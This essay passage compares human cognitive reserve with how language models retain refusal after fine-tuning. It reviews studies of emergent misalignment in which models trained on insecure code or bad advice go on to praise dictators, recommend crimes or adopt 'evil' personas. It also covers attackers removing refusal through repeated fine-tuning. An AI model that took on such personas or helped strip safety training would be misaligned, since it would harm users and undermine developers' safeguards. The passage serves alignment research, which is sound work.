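Alzheimer's disease harms some brain regions more than others, but the damage serves no goal. Fine-tuning is designed to make the training answers more probable, so whoever chooses those answers strongly influences which behaviour changes.

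*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared learned changes with random ones in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The study measured how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers to harmless ones, and how closely the first step of fine-tuning pointed in the direction that would strengthen this preference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, fine-tuning on insecure code scored only 0.019, but that is more than 6,000 times the score of a random direction, 0.0000029. Ordinary chat scored 0.023, slightly more than insecure code, so the score can't identify harmful data, but it does show that training on real text affects this preference far more than a random change of the same size.

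Most of the analogy therefore fails for harmful fine-tuning. Cognitive reserve is about tolerating injury, whereas a model that still refuses after an attacker has trained it to comply has resisted training. Harmless fine-tuning is closer to injury because the loss of refusal is a side effect, although it still results from learning.

*Brain resilience to targeted attack of resting BOLD networks* (Argiris, Stern and Habeck, 2026) used scans of 100 healthy older adults to test whether a brain network's resilience to simulated targeted attack could explain reserve. A simulated attack can remove important connections, but it can't teach the network a new behaviour.

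### What pretraining rehearses

Schooling exercises the abilities that doctors later test, but a model practises refusal in pretraining only where the text contains someone refusing.

Ordinary text may even teach a model the wrong behaviour. In one version of its experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text, and the model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. The rest of the text came from the same collection, so the removed documents had probably taught the model some of the behaviour that post-training must later suppress.

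This difference removes the main reason to expect richer pretraining in general to protect refusal. Text that contains refusals or good conduct could still help, as safety text did in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

### Knowledge can speed up harmful learning

A person's knowledge should help them withstand brain disease or, at worst, make no difference, but a model's knowledge can also make harmful training more effective. For example, a model that has already learned how a swindler talks needs only a little training to talk like one.

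*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this idea with a reinforcement learning experiment. OpenAI researchers rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers on narrow subjects. The models received only a numerical score, with no bad answers to copy, yet many began to misbehave on other subjects. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, one model referred to a "bad boy" persona.

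We do not know how much pretraining on richer text adds to this risk. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data, but the researchers varied model size, not the richness of the pretraining text.

### When training replaces a disposition

Reserve theory treats damage as a loss of ability. Fine-tuning can train a model to have a new character, even when nobody intends it. Some brain diseases also change a person's character, but they don't train the patient in a new one.

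In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for enslaving humans in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf reports this behaviour in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the requests said that the insecure code was for a security course. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the effect also seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

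*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal, in which a model complies with more harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can suggest harm even when the user asked for nothing harmful. Honesty may also be involved, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned too.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning only erodes post-training and lets the pretrained behaviour return. The study compared three versions of a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights: pretrained, post-trained, and fine-tuned on insecure code. The post-trained version gave a low probability to a test sentence expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the other two gave it higher and very similar probabilities. But a pretrained model can continue text in almost any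 voice, so giving a villain's sentence a high probability doesn't mean that the model tends to act like a villain.

OpenAI's researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, its answers were misaligned about as broadly as the ordinary version's. Erosion of refusal can't explain this, because the model had no refusal training to lose, though it may have lost other parts of its training as a helpful assistant. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, so safety training gave some protection there, either as reserve or as a head start.

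In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions between 17% and 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on the same amount of good advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

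To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to get around a model's rules. It weakened features linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. By this account, fine-tuning weakens the model's old disposition and also strengthens a different one.

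Vetter and colleagues then strengthened single features in models that had learned only good advice. Strengthening one feature in the largest model, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning had produced. Only a fifth of the features they picked had such an effect, but randomly chosen ones almost never did. Weakening a feature in a misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in the best cases.

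The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned the patterns from text about bad characters. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the training data must therefore matter as well as its subject.

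Nadaf found a small set of persona patterns that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns changed nothing. However, blocking the persona patterns also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The patterns came from a model that had already been through post-training, so the study doesn't show at which stage they formed. The study also didn't reproduce the original contrast, since insecure code for a security course caused slightly more misbehaviour than unexplained insecure code.

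*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the model switches to an evil persona. The researchers measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts lay from its average activity on the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data produced worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern did not appear consistently when the researchers simply told models to be evil. The same content also caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

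These findings may be compatible, because harmful training could strengthen villain-like features mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Vetter and colleagues showed that such features can cause the behaviour, while Li and colleagues showed that it spreads too unevenly to be a complete change of character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread at all.

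Reserve has no place for any of this. It can describe how much of a behaviour survives, but not which behaviour takes over.

### Fixed weights and spare copies

In people, the protection from cognitive reserve may depend on continued mental activity. *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* links later retirement to less dementia, though this may be because healthier people work longer.

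A randomised trial called ACTIVE avoids that problem. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) describes how the trial assigned 2,802 people aged 65 and over to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to no training. The courses lasted five to six weeks, and half of the trained participants could have booster sessions about one and three years later. Over the next 20 years, 40% of those who had speed training with boosters were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 49% of the untrained group. No other group differed significantly from the untrained one. The benefit may last only if training is renewed, but people who had boosters also had more training in total. A single positive result among six trained groups could also be due to chance.

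Unlike a brain, a deployed model normally stays the same while people use it. Its weights are fixed, so neither refusing requests nor going unused changes its tendency to refuse. The closest equivalent to a booster session in cognitive training is adding examples of refusal to later fine-tuning. This difference matters little for whether rich pretraining protects a model, but it means a model has no equivalent of the age at which symptoms begin. Researchers have to ask instead how much fine-tuning or damage it takes to weaken refusal.

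Patients need reserve because nobody can replace a damaged brain, but a developer can often restore a model's old weights from a saved copy. This changes how useful reserve is more than it changes what reserve means. Reserve would be most useful once a model is in the hands of someone who has no reason to restore it.

Copies also help attackers, who can start again from the same model as often as they like. Suppose refusal survives 90% of fine-tuning attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has an 88% chance of removing refusal at least once, and can then share the modified model. Resistance that usually holds would be valuable against a disease, but it gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

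### Choosing the pretraining

The hypothesis is easier to study in language models because researchers can randomly assign their training. In people, the nearest thing to random assignment is a school reform. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Among more than 100,000 men, each extra year of schooling raised IQ at age 19 by an estimated 3.7 points. This doesn't show that extra schooling reduces the effects of later brain damage.

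With models, researchers can choose the pretraining text, as they did in *Alignment Pretraining*. Family background can't confound its results, though chance differences between single runs still could. Its main comparison, like those from the school reforms, shows a difference in level rather than in the effect of damage.

### Could reserve be just as narrow in people?

Narrowing the analogy can preserve it. If people mainly keep the abilities they have practised, then the counterpart of education is text that gives the model practice in refusing, and we should not expect general text to protect refusal.

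Some evidence suggests that education improves specific skills rather than general ability. Ritchie and colleagues studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten tests at about 70. The statistical model that fitted best linked education directly to seven of those tests, most strongly to remembering a story, and not to general ability. Cognitive training also usually fails to improve untrained abilities, according to Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*. *Long-term studies in cognitive training for older adults* reports that gains in the trained abilities in the ACTIVE trial lasted at least five years, and ten for reasoning and speed.

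But these results concern how well people perform, and an advantage in particular skills is different from protection of those skills against damage. Lövdén and colleagues add that general ability may just be many narrow skills that support one another. If so, education could still have broad effects through those skills.

The evidence on whether different kinds of reserve protect different abilities is mixed. *Why some minds bend, not break* suggests that they do, but calls this preliminary. In *Cognitive and motor reserve in Parkinson's disease*, Anzuino, Di Tella and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in 50 patients. Lifetime mental activity predicted better thinking and the age at which the disease began, but overall lifetime physical activity did not predict even movement symptoms. If each kind of reserve protected only its own abilities, physical activity should have protected movement.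 The study was small and assessed each patient only once.

ACTIVE gives mixed evidence on whether the benefits of training are specific or general. Only speed training worked, which suggests specificity, but this practice at spotting objects on a screen was followed by fewer diagnoses of dementia, which affects many abilities. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) notes that only the speed training became harder as people improved, and that how it works is still unknown. *Interaction between Cognitive Reserve and Biomarkers in Alzheimer Disease* describes some researchers' hypothesis that reserve lies in a general brain network that many tasks can use.

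The narrower analogy is therefore possible but not established. It also explains less, because almost any theory of learning would predict that rehearsing refusal helps a model keep refusing, with or without reserve. The timing fits poorly too, since trained abilities in people lasted for years, while training on 500 million tokens of web text removed the protection that Lu and colleagues had measured.

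### Random damage as the closer parallel

The other part of the defence is stronger, because the objections about learning don't apply to random noise or random pruning. Both also seem much less likely to replace a disposition. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen features, the average rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.2%, even at the most effective strength. That test changed the models' internal activity rather than their weights, but it suggests that a coherent bad character seldom appears by accident.

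Brain damage usually builds up over years while the person keeps learning, whereas noise changes a model's weights all at once. The model can then compensate only through self-repair within each computation.

The larger problem is a lack of evidence about safety behaviours. Daras and colleagues found that varied training made some abilities more robust to random damage, while the work on progressive sensitivity found that longer pretraining made abilities more fragile. Neither study measured refusal. The comparison with the brain is fair, but it leaves out fine-tuning, which is how most people change a model's behaviour.

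### Forgetting and elasticity as rival explanations

Reserve competes with two other ideas, catastrophic forgetting and the elasticity that Ji and colleagues propose. The table compares what each idea predicts.

| Finding | Catastrophic forgetting | Elasticity | Cognitive reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal | Expected | Expected | Expected, but less after richer pretraining |
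| Refusal can fail while most knowledge survives | Not explained | Expected | Not explained |
| Safety text protects refusal only if it comes last | Expected | Not explained | Not expected |
| One example of refusal can restore most refusals | Expected only if little was erased | Not expected | Not explained |
| Harmful advice spreads to other subjects, good advice does not | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |
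| Random noise weakens refusal | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Expected |

Forgetting is the better comparison for harmless fine-tuning. It explains why recent practice matters and why mixing old material into new training helps. But the word "forgetting" wrongly suggests erasure, since fine-tuned models often still recognise harmful requests and can quickly recover their refusals. Interference with the link between recognising harm and refusing would be a better description of these cases.

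Elasticity, unlike forgetting, implies that a model changes in a particular direction, back towards pretraining. This fits the similarity that Giordani found between pretrained and misaligned models. But if a pull towards pretraining were the main cause of emergent misalignment, good advice should have caused some of it too. Vetter and colleagues used equal amounts of good and harmful advice, and only the harmful advice had a substantial effect. Elasticity also doesn't explain why the order of training matters.

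Forgetting and elasticity are explanations of why a model loses a behaviour, while reserve is meant to explain why one model loses more than another after the same change, so it could be true alongside either of them. Sharpness-aware pretraining still provides the clearest result that needs something like reserve to explain it, but that result concerns abilities, not refusal or honesty.
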